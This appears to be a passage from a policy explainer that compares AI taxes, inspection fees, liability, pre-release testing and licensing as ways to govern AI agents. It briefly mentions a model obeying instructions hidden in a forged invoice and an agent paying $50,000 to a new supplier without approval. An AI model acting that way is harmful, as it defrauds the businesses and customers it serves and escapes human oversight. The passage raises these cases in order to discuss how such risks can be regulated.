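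Taxes can also pay for inspectors. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, according to Faivre and Cen. If Casar's 3% rate applied to all of Anthropic's $16.8 billion in revenue from the third quarter of 2026, it would raise about $500 million. Reserving 2% of that for inspection would double the office's budget.

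A charge that succeeds in changing firms' behavior is a poor way to fund inspections, because it raises less money as firms improve, while inspectors still have to check them. A regular fee would provide steadier funding. Faivre and Cen cite the fees that tobacco companies pay toward their own regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration.

Proponents also see a political advantage in using taxes. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but Congress can pass tax changes with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. The Senate's Byrd rule limits how useful this is for safety, because senators can object to a provision if its effect on the budget is merely incidental. A plain tax on AI revenue would probably qualify for reconciliation, but a requirement to supervise agents probably wouldn't, and senators could contest a tax rate that depended on safety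 tests.

### Liability, testing and licensing

Governments can also make firms pay for harm after it happens, require tests before a model goes on sale, or allow certain uses only with a license. The table compares these tools with the tax proposals.

| Measure | Would it change the deployer's choice? | Would it hold back risky uses more? | Effect on oversight | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
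| Data center taxes | Rarely | No | AI checks cost slightly more | Foreign or small private data centers |
| Casar's token tax | Only for marginal tasks | No | AI checks cost slightly more | Downloaded models, if the firm denies cutting jobs |
| Compute tax | Depends on the rate | Possibly, for powerful new models | AI checks cost more | Foreign data centers |
| Payroll tax cut | Only for marginal tasks | No | Human review costs less | None needed |
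| Charge on unchecked actions | Yes, if high enough | Yes | Firms check more | Superficial checks |
| Liability | Yes, if victims can trace the harm | Yes | Firms check more | Having too little money to pay |
| Testing before release | Only by changing which models are for sale | Yes, for faults in the model | Little direct effect | Untested models from abroad |
| Licensing | Yes | Yes | Can require checks | Unlicensed use |

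Liability doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm in advance, and it rewards any precaution that works, while a tax rewards only those written into the law. A uniform tax also lets the firms that bear the least of the harm deploy first. But a liability case may take years, and by then thousands of firms could be relying on an agent with the same fault. A charge on unchecked actions applies from the first day, even to firms that couldn't pay for a large accident.

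Some members of Congress already prefer testing as a safety tool. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, Warner announced his data center tax as part of a package that also includes the first federal requirement for access to the most advanced models before release. He would use testing to deal with dangerous models and taxes to deal with data centers.

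Under Rep. Jay Obernolte's June 2026 draft of *The Great American AI Act*, licensed outside organizations would audit the developers of advanced models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets, while the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, supported them. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce them, the rules were "just words on paper." A fee on AI companies could pay for that staff.

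Both proposals focus on developers. A test before release can find that a model obeys instructions hidden in a forged invoice, and the developer can then fix it. The test can't show whether a particular wholesaler will let the model pay $50,000 to a new supplier without asking anyone.

Licensing can deal with that choice directly. A bank regulator could let agents answer customers' questions freely but require a license before they move customers' money, with limits on how much the agents can send and tests of whoever approves the payments. The license fee could cover the cost of inspection. Requiring a license from every wholesaler with an invoice agent would be slow and expensive, and large firms could comply more easily than small ones. Licensing suits banks better, because regulators already inspect them and a fault in a widely used agent could empty many accounts in a day.
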